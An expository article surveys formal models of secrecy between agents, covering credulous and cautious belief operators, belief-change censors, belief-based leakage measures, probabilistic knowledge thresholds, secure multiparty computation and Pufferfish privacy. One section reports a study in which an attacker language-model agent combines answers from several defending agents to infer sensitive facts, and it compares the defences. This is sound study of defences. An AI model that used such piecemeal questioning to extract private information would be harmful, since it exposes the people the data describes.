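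In Krümpelmann and Kern-Isberner's example, Alfred is married to Beatriz, has two children with her, and has begun an affair with a new colleague, Carla. Beatriz must not even suspect the affair. Carla might lose interest if she learned about the children, but Alfred is content if she doesn't know about them for sure. His secrets are

$$(\text{affair}, Bel_{cred}, \text{Beatriz}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad (\text{children}, Bel_{caut}, \text{Carla}).$$

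Suppose Alfred wants to tell Beatriz that he is having dinner with a colleague. In his view of her, this statement fits a picture in which the dinner is about work and another in which he is having an affair. The credulous operator yields the affair because one picture contains it, so he has to say something else. He also wants to tell Carla that he must be at a school by four. This fits a picture in which he has children and another in which he is collecting a nephew. The cautious operator doesn't yield the children because only one picture contains them, so he may mention the school. Had he chosen the credulous operator for this secret too, he couldn't have mentioned it. Under either operator, he can't tell Carla that he is collecting his daughter, because every picture would then contain a child.

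There can be more than two grades of protection. With probabilities, an operator $Bel_x$ yields every sentence that *b* believes with a probability of at least $x$, and a lower threshold gives stronger protection. *Angerona* (Krümpelmann, Janus and Kern-Isberner, 2014) describes a later version of the framework, which also requires that an operator never yield both a sentence and its negation. The credulous operator breaks this rule whenever one picture contains an affair and another contains its absence, and so does any probability threshold of one half or less. A designer who wants the stronger grades has to drop this requirement.

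### When the agent is unsure what the other has heard

Alfred may not know whether Beatriz overheard him on the phone last night. His view of her then contains two candidate states, one in which she heard the call and one in which she didn't. Krümpelmann and Kern-Isberner define the two operators for a set $S$ of candidate states as follows:

$$\varphi \in Bel_{caut}(S) \iff b \text{ can infer } \varphi \text{ in every state in } S,$$

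$$\varphi \in Bel_{cred}(S) \iff b \text{ can infer } \varphi \text{ in at least one state in } S.$$

The operators now deal with Alfred's uncertainty about Beatriz, rather than hers about him as in the dinner example, so a safe state guarantees something different. If $S$ contains Beatriz's actual state and the credulous operator doesn't yield the affair, then she can't infer it in any candidate state, including the actual one. With the cautious operator, a safe state means only that she can't infer it in *some* candidate state, which may not be her actual one.

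An agent in this position may want a finer classification of its actions than safe and unsafe. *Reasoning on Secrecy Constraints under Uncertainty to Classify Possible Actions*, a later paper by the same group (Biskup, Kern-Isberner and colleagues, 2014), addresses this problem. The two operators are enough for a simple classification. Suppose the tank doesn't know whether the tracker knows its region, and the tracker can infer the location from the region together with low fuel.

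| The tank's answer | If the tracker lacks the region | If the tracker has the region | Safe under |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I have plenty of ammunition" | No inference | No inference | Both operators |
| "My fuel is low" | No inference | Infers the location | The cautious operator only |
| "I am at the support centre in region 4" | Infers the location | Infers the location | Neither |

A tank that urgently needs fuel could take the risk in the second row and still refuse the answer in the third. Krümpelmann and Kern-Isberner want agents to weigh secrets against goals in this way, and even to reveal a secret when a goal is important enough. Their definition of a secrecy-preserving agent doesn't allow this, because it requires every reachable state to be safe. The agent would have to lower the secret's grade first.

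### The relation to total secrecy

Total secrecy, under which *b* can never rule out any state of *a*, is a special case of this framework. We can express it with triples by giving *a* one secret for each of its possible states $s$: the sentence "*a* is not in state $s$". Since *b* can infer this sentence exactly when it has ruled out $s$, all these secrets are safe exactly when *b* has not ruled out any state of *a*.

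Krümpelmann and Kern-Isberner prove the connection for a broader notion, policy-based secrecy, which Biskup and Tadros introduced in 2010. A policy lists properties of *a* that *b* must not rule out. A property may be true in several ways, and *b* may exclude some of them as long as one remains. For example, a policy can let the tracker learn that the tank is not in the north, provided the tracker can't exclude every place except the support centre. According to SFB 876, the Dortmund research centre behind this work, Halpern and O'Neill's own notions are not expressive enough for the confidentiality that databases need.

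The theorem assumes that *a* has a complete view of *b*, meaning that the only candidate state in the view is *b*'s actual one. Under this assumption, *a* maintains policy-based secrecy with respect to *b* if and only if *a*'s state is safe in every situation that can arise in the system.

Some secrets fit the triples but none of these stricter definitions. For example, Dave is married and not having an affair, but he doesn't want his jealous wife to believe he is having one. The stricter definitions protect only facts about the state *a* is really in, so they can't cover an affair that isn't happening. A triple can contain any sentence, true or false. The tank's list of every possible location likewise covers places where the tank is not.

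### A safe state after a leak

Suppose a neighbour tells Beatriz about the affair, and nobody mentions this to Alfred. Beatriz now believes the secret, but Alfred's view of her hasn't changed. Even the credulous operator doesn't derive the affair from that view, so his state is safe by definition.

Alfred did nothing to cause this, so it would not violate data security either. But the criterion also allows leaks that the agent does cause. Suppose the neighbour tells Beatriz only that she saw Alfred and Carla in a restaurant on Tuesday, and Beatriz assumes it was a work dinner. Alfred doesn't know about this conversation and tells Beatriz that he spent Tuesday evening alone at the office. She realises that he is lying and concludes that he is having an affair. In his view of her, the remark suggests only that he works too much. His state is therefore safe before and after he speaks, although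 his words gave the secret away. Data security would forbid the remark if, in even one possible history, Beatriz had heard about the restaurant and his words led her to discover the affair.

Krümpelmann and Kern-Isberner set this problem aside in their definitions by disregarding any source of information that *b* has apart from *a*, and they leave such sources to future work. If *a* is the only source, it can know everything *b* has heard by keeping a careful record of its own messages, though it still can't know how *b* reasons. This assumption does not hold for the tank, which was in trouble because the tracker had other sources.

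A subjective criterion also seems to reward ignorance. Krümpelmann and colleagues concede that a completely ignorant agent would never violate secrecy from its own point of view, since it would ignore every violation. They therefore propose four conditions on how an agent updates its state:

- The agent's own actions leave its secrets unchanged. Otherwise it could make any action safe by dropping the secret.
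- After each perception, the state is safe again. If the agent perceives that *b* has learned a secret, it has to weaken or drop that secret.
- The agent weakens a secret only after a violation, and then as little as possible.
- After an action, the agent's view of everyone who noticed the action contains the information they got from it.

Alfred meets all four conditions in the restaurant case. He kept his secrets, added his remark to his view of Beatriz, and perceived nothing that he had to acknowledge. The conditions prevent an agent from ignoring what it has seen and done, but they don't give it information it never observed.

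The second condition can lead an agent to reveal a secret because it wrongly believes the other agent already knows it. In the *Angerona* example, an employee wants to attend a strike committee meeting without his boss finding out, because she puts everyone who attends on a list of people to fire. If he is convinced that she overheard his call to the committee, he has to give up the secret even if he is wrong, and may then tell her about the meeting himself. The two-sided check in *Secure Agents* fails in the same way when the tank overestimates what the tracker already has.

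Under this condition, the mere possibility that the other agent has learned a secret can force an agent to lower its protection from the strongest grade. The employee doesn't want his boss even to suspect him, so he uses the credulous operator. Suppose he hears a noise outside his door during the call and thinks it merely possible that she was listening. In one of the two candidate states she can infer that he will attend, so the credulous operator yields the secret and his state is no longer safe. He has to reduce the protection to the cautious grade, under which he may drop hints as long as she might still not know. If the secret had had the cautious grade from the start, he would not have had to change it after the noise.

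### Are the global definitions too strict?

Krümpelmann and Kern-Isberner defend their approach by arguing that global definitions are too strict for realistic agents. Such definitions assume a complete view of the system, which no agent has, and permit almost no information flow. Agents need to exchange information to reach their goals, so every unnecessary restriction makes those goals harder to reach. Halpern and O'Neill themselves had named weakening secrecy definitions for practical use as a major task for future work.

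The complaint about information flow is justified for total secrecy, but it is much weaker for policy-based secrecy and data security, which protect only the information named in a policy or a list.

Their other objection is that *a* needs complete information about *b* to satisfy the stricter definitions. They infer this from the theorem about policy-based secrecy, in which *a* has a complete view of *b*. They add that two agents with secrets from each other could never both satisfy the definitions, since neither can have a complete view of an agent that is hiding something.

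But total secrecy doesn't require the complete view used in their translation. Suppose *a* is unsure which state *b* is in, uses the credulous operator, and always includes *b*'s actual state among the candidates. If total secrecy holds, *b* can't rule out anything in any of its possible states, so no set of candidates yields a secret and *a* is always safe. Conversely, if *a* is always safe, then *b*'s actual state never rules anything out, which is total secrecy. The equivalence therefore also holds for an uncertain agent. Complete information can matter only for policies that protect different things in different situations.

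An agent can also satisfy a global definition without knowing that it does. The tank that encrypted its radio message with a one-time pad needed no view of the tracker's beliefs. But an uncertain agent usually cannot tell which of its useful answers meet the definition.

There is a better argument for the subjective criterion. An agent can act only on what it believes, so a rule for its conduct has to use a condition that it can test, and a safe state is such a condition. The owner of the secret, however, wants to know whether *b* believes it. A safe state settles that question only if the following holds for every secret $(\varphi, Bel, b)$:

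$$b \text{ really believes } \varphi \;\Rightarrow\; \varphi \in Bel(V_b(E)).$$

The check is sound only if the agent's view never underestimates what *b* concludes. Then a safe state means that *b* believes none of the secrets. But this condition again calls for an overestimate, which the approach was meant to avoid. If the agent relies on its best guess instead, it can answer more questions, but the secrets' safety depends on how accurate that guess is.

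### Requests to change a belief, and plans

In the Dortmund dissertation *Belief Change Operations under Confidentiality Requirements in Multiagent Systems*, Tadros (2013) proves that an agent can keep its secrets when another agent sends it updates and revisions as well as questions. Updates report that the world has changed, while revisions bring new information about an unchanged world. The reaction to such a request can reveal as much as the answer to a question. If the tracker asks the tank to record that its fuel is low, and the tank replies that this is already recorded, the tracker learns the fuel level without asking for it.

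Tadros's agent simulates what the requester would conclude and refuses a request that might reveal a secret. Its secrets can include earlier beliefs as well as current ones. For example, a tank could hide where it previously believed it was. She proves that refusals are effective for two operations: an update operator for a simple logical database and a revision operator for an agent that draws conclusions with exceptions.

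Both proofs rest on postulates about the requester, including how it reasons about the answering agent's beliefs and about how that agent forms them. In both cases, the simulated requester concludes only what is certain, so the proofs don't cover a requester that draws uncertain conclusions. They also cover only two agents. Tadros therefore provides a proof that the secrets stay hidden, which a best guess does not, but only for a requester whose abilities the designer has fixed in advance.

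Her agent handles requests as they arrive and doesn't plan. Krümpelmann and colleagues argue that an agent should consider secrecy earlier, while it is still choosing what to do, because a censor that inspects finished actions can only block or alter them. For example, an employee might test a whole plan against his view of the boss before he speaks to her. He may then notice that asking for the day of the meeting off would give him away, and look for another way to attend. Krümpelmann and colleagues implemented agents of this kind in the Angerona software.

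### Language models that guess what a questioner knows

How well this works depends on how well an agent can guess what another could infer. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) tested this with language models in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*. They divided information among several agents so that none of them could reveal the answer alone. In one scenario, a questioner called Alice wants to know which employees flew to Honolulu at the company's expense. She asks separate questions about flights, payments, personal details and approvals. Without a defence, the agents answer them all, and she identifies Jane Smith from the marketing department.

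The test used 119 scenarios and compared sensitive inferences like this one with harmless ones. Alice always ran on the model Qwen3-32B, and the defending agents ran on Qwen3-32B, Gemini-2.5-pro or GPT-5. Patil and colleagues gave Alice a correct plan of what to ask, so that a leak would not depend on her ability to plan.

In the *theory of mind* defence, each defender estimates what Alice already knows and refuses to answer if she could use the answer to infer something sensitive. The defender also has a list of sensitive combinations and a record of earlier questions. The defence is close to a safe-state check, but uses a language model in place of the belief operator.

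Each cell below shows the percentage of sensitive scenarios in which Alice failed to infer the secret, followed by the percentage of harmless scenarios in which she got the right answer.

| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini-2.5-pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning only | 31.1 / 68.9 | 34.1 / 65.9 | 70.5 / 63.6 |
| The same, with the list and earlier questions | 29.8 / 64.4 | 39.1 / 73.9 | 92.1 / 64.0 |
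| Theory of mind | 88.8 / 57.1 | 96.6 / 52.9 | 94.2 / 61.6 |
| Several votes by one defender | 97.1 / 57.4 | 92.7 / 61.0 | 81.1 / 65.6 |
| Votes by all defenders | 86.5 / 70.2 | 89.9 / 69.7 | 88.0 / 66.3 |

Theory of mind blocked between 89 and 97 per cent of the sensitive inferences. Compared with step-by-step reasoning alone, it reduced success on harmless tasks by about 12 percentage points for Qwen, 13 for Gemini and 2 for GPT-5.

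The lowest blocking rates overstate how well the defenders did, because they count every failure by Alice, including those caused by her own mistakes. Against Qwen defenders that only reasoned step by step, she succeeded in 68.9 per cent of the sensitive scenarios and the same share of the harmless ones. The two shares were also equal for Gemini, at 65.9 per cent, so on this measure these defenders did not distinguish dangerous questions from harmless ones.

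It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from modelling Alice. GPT-5 already blocked 92.1 per cent using just the list and the earlier questions, and estimating her knowledge added only 2.1 points. Estimating it added nearly 60 points for each of the other two models. But Qwen did at least as well on both measures without a separate estimate of what Alice knew, when the defender voted several times and refused if any vote was against answering. Some of the benefit may therefore come from refusing more readily. Small differences in the table also deserve caution. This voting rule should block at least as much as a single vote, yet GPT-5 blocked 11 points less with it.

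In the last defence, all the defenders share their records of questions and answers, and any one can veto an answer. Each can then see what Alice has learned from the others, as the tank could if the command centre copied it on its messages to the tracker. This blocked sensitive inferences 2 to 7 percentage points less often than theory of mind did, but its success rate on harmless tasks was 5 to 17 points higher. Patil and colleagues also measured how often a defence both blocked a sensitive inference and allowed the matching harmless one. Gemini with shared records did best, at 61.8 per cent, while theory of mind scored between 49 and 59 per cent.

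These rates apply to one attacker. Alice had a correct plan, which most questioners would have to find for themselves, but a stronger model might have made better use of the fragments she collected. The defenders also had help, since they were given the list of sensitive combinations. A designer in the tank's position would have to write that list herself, and she might not think of the support centre.

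## Putting probabilities on what the other agent believes

Most of the criteria so far treat an inference as something that the receiving agent either makes or doesn't make. In practice, a tracker that hears of low fuel may only think it more likely that the tank is at the support centre. Suppose it first considers ten places equally likely, one of them the support centre. It thinks that 80 per cent of tanks at the centre are low on fuel and 10 per cent of tanks elsewhere. By Bayes' rule, a report of low fuel raises its probability for the centre from 10 per cent to

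$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.1} \approx 47\%.$$

The tank's designer has to decide whether that is too much. She can limit how much the tracker learns from an answer, or how confident it is afterwards. Checking either limit requires the tracker's prior, which the tank can't see.

### Leakage as a gain in accuracy

Clarkson, Myers and Schneider, in *Belief in Information Flow*, measure what an attacker learns by running a program on secret data. Earlier work measured the reduction in the attacker's uncertainty, which gives the wrong result when the attacker starts with a false belief.

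Their example is a program that checks a password, which is A, B or C. A usually reliable informant has told the attacker that it is A, so he gives A a probability of 98 per cent, and B and C 1 per cent each. He tries A, but the password is C and the program rejects him. He now gives B and C 50 per cent each. Entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, has risen from 0.16 bits to 1 bit, so by the older measures no information leaked. But his belief is much closer to the truth, because the probability he gives the correct password has risen from 1 to 50 per cent.

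Clarkson and colleagues therefore compare the attacker's belief with the actual secret $s$. If he gives $s$ the probability $b(s)$, his distance from the truth is $-\log_2 b(s)$, which is zero when he is certain of it. The leakage is the amount by which this distance falls when his belief changes from $b$ to $b'$:

$$Q = \log_2 \frac{1}{b(s)} - \log_2 \frac{1}{b'(s)} = \log_2 \frac{b'(s)}{b(s)}.$$

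The wrong guess leaks $\log_2(0.5/0.01) \approx 5.64$ bits. This is more than the two bits that are enough to store one of three passwords, because the attacker was so badly mistaken. If he then tries B and fails again, he becomes certain of C and gains one more bit. The total, 6.64 bits, is what he would have gained by going from 1 per cent to certainty in one step. Clarkson and colleagues prove that the leakage from a series of attempts always adds up in this way.

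Leakage can also be negative. Suppose a faulty program reverses its verdict one time in ten. The attacker tries A, the password is C, and the program lets him in by mistake. The probability he assigns to C falls from 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent, a leakage of roughly −3 bits. Clarkson and colleagues call negative leakage misinformation. Averaged over both verdicts, the faulty program leaks about 2.3 bits in this situation, compared with 5.6 for a correct program.

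Clarkson, Myers and Schneider (2009) show that a program that makes no random choices can't misinform anyone who reasons correctly about it. Its output rules out only situations other than the actual one, so the probability of the actual one can't fall. This applies to the complete secret but not to each part of it. When the tank truthfully said, "If I am at the support centre, I need a repair," the tracker became less confident that it was at the centre. But if the tank was there and needed a repair, the tracker's probability for that combination rose from 1/4 to 1/3.

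The owner of a secret can't work out how much the attacker now knows from the number of bits leaked. After the leak of 5.64 bits, the attacker had only an even chance of naming the password. If the password had been A, his first guess would have leaked just 0.03 bits and left him certain of it.

The largest possible leak also depends on how wrong the attacker may be. Suppose there are $n$ passwords and he gives each a probability of at least $\epsilon/n$. Clarkson and colleagues calculate that a wrong guess then leaks at most

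$$-\log_2\!\left(\epsilon \cdot \frac{n-1}{n}\right) \text{ bits}.$$

With $\epsilon = 1$, the attacker must consider all passwords equally likely, and for about a million passwords the limit is roughly a millionth of a bit. With $\epsilon = 1/100$, the limit for the same program is 6.6 bits. Hamadou, Palamidessi and Sassone, in *Quantifying Leakage in the Presence of Unreliable Sources of Information*, also allow for attackers whose information is inaccurate, misleading or out of date. They combine the belief-based approach with min-entropy, a measure based on the attacker's chance of guessing the secret in one try.

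### A limit on the asker's confidence

Mardziel, Magill and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge-based Security Policies using Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation*, limit what the asker may end up believing. The answering agent keeps a model of the asker's belief, in the form of a probability for each possible value of the secret, and its owner chooses a threshold $t$. The agent answers a question only if

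$$P(s \mid o) \le t \quad \text{for every possible answer } o \text{ and every value } s.$$

When deciding whether to answer a query, the agent considers every possible answer, including those it knows to be false, so that a refusal reveals nothing, as in simulatable auditing. If it answers, it updates its model of the other agent's beliefs with the answer it gave.

Suppose the secret is a woman's birthday. Her agent assumes that a website assigns equal probability to all 365 days, and the threshold for any single day is 1/5. On day 260 of the year, the site asks whether her birthday falls within the seven days starting that day. "Yes" would leave seven days with a probability of 1/7 each, and "no" would leave 358 days with a probability of 1/358 each. Both probabilities are below the threshold, so the agent answers.

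Suppose the agent answers "no". The next day, the site asks the same question about days 261 to 267. It has already ruled out days 260 to 266, so "yes" would now reveal day 267, and the agent must refuse. Each day that the site waits adds one day to the question that it has not ruled out. The agent can answer again on day 265, when "yes" would leave five possible days, 267 to 271.

If the first answer had been "yes", the agent would also have to refuse the next day's question. The site would have narrowed the possibilities to days 260 to 266, and a "no" about days 261 to 267 would leave only day 260. Any question that splits those seven days into two groups leaves at most three days in one of them, so the agent can't answer it.

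This rule limits the asker's final confidence, whereas data security compares what the asker knows before and after the answer. The difference matters if the asker already knows the secret. The asker's prior is the average of its possible later beliefs, so if the model gives some value of the secret a probability above the threshold, at least one possible answer will leave that probability above the threshold. The agent must then refuse every question, including those that would reveal nothing new. The naive rule for agents had the same fault, although here the fault depends only on what the model contains.

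The threshold also protects only the exact value. *Knowledge-based Security Policies*, a set of slides on the same work, gives the example of a bank customer who lets nobody be more than 0.01 per cent certain of the amount of any transaction. At least 10,000 amounts must then remain possible, but counted in cents they could all lie within a range of 100 dollars. Similarly, a tracker limited to a probability of 1/5 may still know that the tank is in one of five neighbouring fields. A designer who also wants to hide the region needs a separate threshold for it.

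### Errors on the safe side

The agent can list 365 days, but listing every possible value is impractical for larger secrets. A birth date within a span of 37 years, a five-digit postcode and a sex together have about 2.7 billion possible values. Mardziel and colleagues therefore store beliefs as geometric shapes with probabilities attached, such as "days 1 to 365, each with probability 1/365". Each answer cuts the shapes into pieces. The program can merge pieces to limit their number, which makes the calculation faster but less exact.

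An approximate calculation can be dangerous because it may underestimate what the asker knows, while an exact one is often impractical, as Calderón Trilla, Hicks and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation*, point out. The approximation must therefore err only towards higher confidence. It isn't enough to overestimate every probability, because updating a belief involves a division:

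$$P(s \mid o) = \frac{P(s \text{ and } o)}{P(o)}.$$

In the birthday case, the correct probability of day 263 after a "yes" is $(1/365)/(7/365) = 1/7$. If the program overestimated the probability of "yes" as 14/365, it would get 1/14 and might allow a question that it should refuse. It therefore needs an upper bound on the numerator and a *lower* bound on the denominator. With a lower bound of 4/365, it would get 1/4 and refuse a harmless question, but the secret would be safe. Mardziel and colleagues describe their method as the first of its kind designed to keep this step sound.

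In their experiments, several useful queries ran efficiently, especially compared with exact inference by sampling. Of the shapes they used, full polyhedra allow any linear limits on several variables together, octagons allow simple limits on pairs of variables, and intervals limit each variable separately. Restricting the program to octagons or intervals made it dramatically faster, with little or no loss of precision on their benchmarks. But *Knowledge-Oriented Secure Multiparty Computation* (Mardziel, Hicks and colleagues, 2012) reports that tracking the asker's belief still takes orders of magnitude longer than answering the question.

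### When the asker knows more than the model assumes

These precautions don't help if the model starts from the wrong prior. Suppose the website has learned from an old photograph that the birthday lies between days 264 and 273. It gives each of the ten days a probability of 1/10, which is below the threshold. On day 260 it asks its question and gets "yes". Only days 264, 265 and 266 remain, so its probability for each rises to 1/3. In the agent's model the probability is only 1/7, so the agent doesn't notice that the site has passed the threshold.

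The guarantee holds for an asker that reasons perfectly and has no other source of information. Mardziel and colleagues leave open how the agent estimates the asker's prior, though they suggest public sources such as census data for personal facts like birthdays and incomes. Such data may describe a stranger's beliefs about a person, but not a friend's.

Small errors in the prior cause only limited errors in the estimate of what the asker believes. Suppose the asker's real prior for each day is between $1/r$ and $r$ times the assumed one. After a true answer, the asker's probability for a day is at most $r^2$ times the model's figure, because the assumed prior may be too low by a factor of $r$ for that day and too high by the same factor for the remaining days taken together. Further answers don't raise this bound, because they only change which days remain.

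If $r = 1.1$, a "yes" on day 260 leaves the asker's probability for any one day at no more than $1.21/7$, about 17 per cent, which is still under the threshold. If $r = 1.2$, the limit is about 21 per cent, which is over it. The owner can allow for such errors by dividing the threshold by $r^2$. But no value of $r$ covers the site with the photograph, which has ruled out 355 days that are possible under the model.

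Askers who share their answers cause the same problem. Suppose one site asks on day 260 and gets "no". A second site, which has never asked before, asks on day 261 and gets "yes". The agent models each site separately, and each answer is safe under that site's model. But the two answers together reveal that the birthday is day 267. To prevent this, the agent would have to use one model for everyone who might share answers.

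A designer who is unsure which prior the other agent holds may have no single most cautious prior to choose. One tracker may think tanks at the support centre are waiting for fuel, and so take low fuel as a sign that a tank is there. Another may think they have just refuelled, and so take plenty of fuel as the sign. A tank that models only the first tracker may reveal its location to the second by reporting plenty of fuel. To be safe against both, the tank has to check its answer against each prior.

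### Joint computation on secret inputs

Several priors are also needed when every party has a secret. *Secure multiparty computation* is a family of cryptographic protocols that let parties compute a function of their secrets without revealing those secrets to one another. Each party learns only the result and whatever follows from it. The result itself may reveal too much, so Mardziel and colleagues ask when a party should agree to take part.

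Suppose two parties have secret numbers $x_1$ and $x_2$ from 1 to 10 and want to know whether $x_1 \le x_2$. If $x_2$ is 5, a "yes" leaves the second party with five possibilities for $x_1$. If $x_2$ is 1, a "yes" tells the second party that $x_1$ is 1. The first party can't tell how much a "yes" would reveal, because it can't see $x_2$.

In the *belief set* method, each party keeps a set of beliefs that each other party might hold, one for each secret the other might have. A party refuses if any of these beliefs could exceed its threshold after any possible result. The parties derive the sets from a shared public prior, so everyone can predict every refusal, and a refusal reveals nothing. The soundness proof shows that if the set kept for a party contains its actual belief at the start, the updated set contains its updated belief.

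Belief sets can be very restrictive. Mardziel and colleagues imagine three people whose fortunes are between 10 and 100 million dollars, in whole millions, with every combination equally likely. The first has 20 million and wants to know whether either of the others is richer. If neither is, she can narrow each of their fortunes to 11 values. But the others don't know how much she has, and if she had only 10 million, the same result would reveal both their fortunes exactly. So they refuse to answer at any threshold below 1.

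The second method, *SMC belief tracking*, moves the check inside the secure computation. The protocol uses everyone's real secrets to calculate what each party could learn, then sends each party either the result or a rejection. The first person's real fortune is 20 million, and no possible result would lead her to assign a probability above 1/11 to any value of another person's fortune. She therefore gets the result if the others' thresholds are at least 1/11. Over all possible fortunes, the highest probability stayed at or below about 6 per cent in at least three quarters of cases, compared with 1 per cent at the start.

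Between questions, the protocol must store the secrets, thresholds and beliefs without letting any party see them. It splits them into random-looking shares, one per party, which reveal nothing unless all the parties combine them.

The soundness proof for SMC belief tracking relies on each party's being able to predict its own rejection. It knows its own secret and the question, and the thresholds are public. For the same reason, no party may see whether another was rejected. Suppose the two numbers now run from 0 to 9, the question is again whether $x_1 \le x_2$, and the first party's threshold is 3/5. The protocol must reject the second party if $x_2$ is 0, because "yes" would mean that $x_1$ is 0, and if $x_2$ is 8, because "no" would mean that $x_1$ is 9. For any other $x_2$, it can send the result. If the first party saw a rejection, it would know that $x_2$ is 0 or 8. (Mardziel and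 colleagues name 9 instead of 8, but if $x_2$ is 9, the result is always "yes" and reveals nothing.)

Some questions work well even with belief sets. One example is whether three numbers from 1 to 100 are all within a distance $w$ of their average. If $w$ is 0, "yes" reveals that all three are equal. If $w$ is 2, no party's probability for another's number can exceed 1/4, and if $w$ is 16, it can't exceed 1/20. Adding noise also helps. When the question is which of the three parties is strictly the richest, the exact result can reveal a fortune completely, but giving a random result in a tenth of cases lowers the worst-case probability to about one half.

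SMC belief tracking allows more questions but is much harder to run. Belief tracking is already slow as ordinary computation, and secure computation is orders of magnitude slower. The belief tracker is also recursive, and secure computation protocols handle recursive programs badly. Mardziel and colleagues only simulated this method with ordinary software, so they have no running times for a secure version. They did build a simple version of the belief set method, which goes through the beliefs one by one. SMC belief tracking also prevents a party from seeing how much the others have learned about its secret, since that would reveal something about their own secrets.

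The proofs for both methods assume that the parties follow the protocol, don't collude and don't communicate outside it. A command centre that talks to the tracker separately would break the last of these assumptions. The proofs also assume that nobody's choice of question depends on a secret, and that the public prior correctly describes what everyone believed at the start.

### Protecting against a stated set of priors

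Kifer and Machanavajjhala, in *Pufferfish*, make the choice of priors part of the definition of privacy. A designer who uses their framework specifies three things:

- the potential secrets;
- the pairs of secrets that a receiver must not be able to tell apart;
- the set $\mathbb{D}$ of priors that a receiver might have.

The pairs determine which inferences count as harmful. For example, a hospital can include the pair "Bob has cancer" and "Bob has AIDS" but leave out the pair "Bob is ill" and "Bob is healthy". A receiver is then allowed to learn that Bob is ill, but not which of the two diseases he has.

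A randomised mechanism $M$ satisfies the definition if, for every output $\omega$, every listed pair of secrets $s_i$ and $s_j$, and every prior $\theta$ in $\mathbb{D}$ that considers both possible,

$$P(M = \omega \mid s_i, \theta) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M = \omega \mid s_j, \theta),$$

and the same holds with $s_i$ and $s_j$ exchanged. This means that no output changes the receiver's odds between the two secrets by a factor of more than $e^\varepsilon$.

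In the tank example, let the pair be "at the support centre" and "elsewhere". The tracker from the start of this section considers low fuel eight times as likely at the centre as elsewhere. A truthful report of low fuel therefore multiplies its odds by 8, from 1 to 9 up to 8 to 9, which is the 47 per cent calculated earlier. If the designer allows a factor of only 2, the tank has to give a false report some of the time. How often it can tell the truth depends on the priors she includes:

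| How the tracker may think fuel and place are related | Highest share of truthful reports |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 100% |
| Fuel is low in 60% of tanks at the centre and 20% elsewhere | 86% |
| Fuel is low in 80% of tanks at the centre and 10% elsewhere | 73% |
| In any way, including that fuel is low only at the centre and always there | 67% |

A tank that chose its reports by tossing a coin would be right half the time, so even in the second row the reports lose much of their value. The choice of priors is also risky. If the designer assumes the prior in the first row but the tracker's actual prior is the one in the third, the tank always tells the truth, and the tracker's odds change by a factor of 8.

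A large database allows a wider choice of priors to protect against. Kifer and Machanavajjhala prove that protecting against all priors requires every output to be almost equally likely for any two databases. An army that reported how many of its tanks were low on fuel would have to give nearly the same distribution of answers whether none or all of them were low. Differential privacy corresponds to protecting against a smaller set, made up of every prior that treats people's records as independent. Adding even one prior with correlated records breaks this equivalence.

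At the other extreme, a designer can protect against a single prior. Suppose a clinic wants to publish how many of 10,000 people have an illness. It assumes that the receiver gives each person a 10 per cent chance of having it, independently of the others, and it allows the receiver's odds about any one person to change by a factor of up to 2. If the count is 1,000, the clinic can publish it exactly, because the receiver expected that number and learns nothing about any one person. A count of 1,500 would multiply the odds that a particular person was in the data and ill, rather than absent, by 1.5. Under Kifer and Machanavajjhala's algorithm for this case, the clinic can publish exact counts between about 530 and 1,820, though it sometimes adds noise near the ends of this range and always adds noise outside it.

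Kifer and Machanavajjhala consider this definition very weak because it guarantees little if the receiver has a different prior. If the receiver had expected only 250 cases, an exact count of 1,000 would change the same odds by a factor of 4. They also note that a publisher with no doubts about the prior might as well publish the prior instead of the data.

Their alternative, *hedging privacy*, allows the publisher's prior $f^*$ to be wrong. The receiver may have any prior $f$ under which people's records are independent draws from the same distribution. But the mechanism doesn't protect against $f$ itself. It protects against a mixture that gives $f^*$ a small weight $\alpha$ and $f$ the rest:

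$$(1 - \alpha)\, f(\text{data}) + \alpha\, f^*(\text{data}).$$

If $f$ predicts the data about as well as $f^*$ or better, the mixture is almost the same as $f$, and the receiver learns no more than the definition allows. If $f$ predicts the data far worse, $f^*$ dominates the mixture despite its small weight, and the mechanism offers no real protection against a receiver with that prior. Kifer and Machanavajjhala accept this because such a receiver's conclusions aren't plausible. The receiver who expected 250 cases is in this position when the true count is 1,000.

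With $\alpha = 0.001$ and the same factor of 2, the range in which the clinic can publish exact counts shrinks to roughly 940 to 1,075. With only 1,000 people, there is no such range, because there are too few records to show that the clinic's prior is better than the rival priors, so the clinic always adds noise. It also adds noise if its prior is badly wrong, for example if 2,000 of the 10,000 people turn out to be ill. A poor prior therefore makes the published counts less accurate but does not weaken privacy, at least against the receivers in the set.

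Hedging privacy disregards implausible priors, which makes sense if conclusions do harm only when they are well-founded. It doesn't suit the tank's list, which is meant to keep the tracker from inferring any location, including a wrong one.

Even this larger set leaves out some well-informed receivers. A receiver who knows the health of the other 9,999 people doesn't regard their records as draws from one distribution. An exact count would tell this receiver whether the last person is ill. To protect that person, the clinic has to include priors like this receiver's in the set, and then it can no longer publish exact counts.
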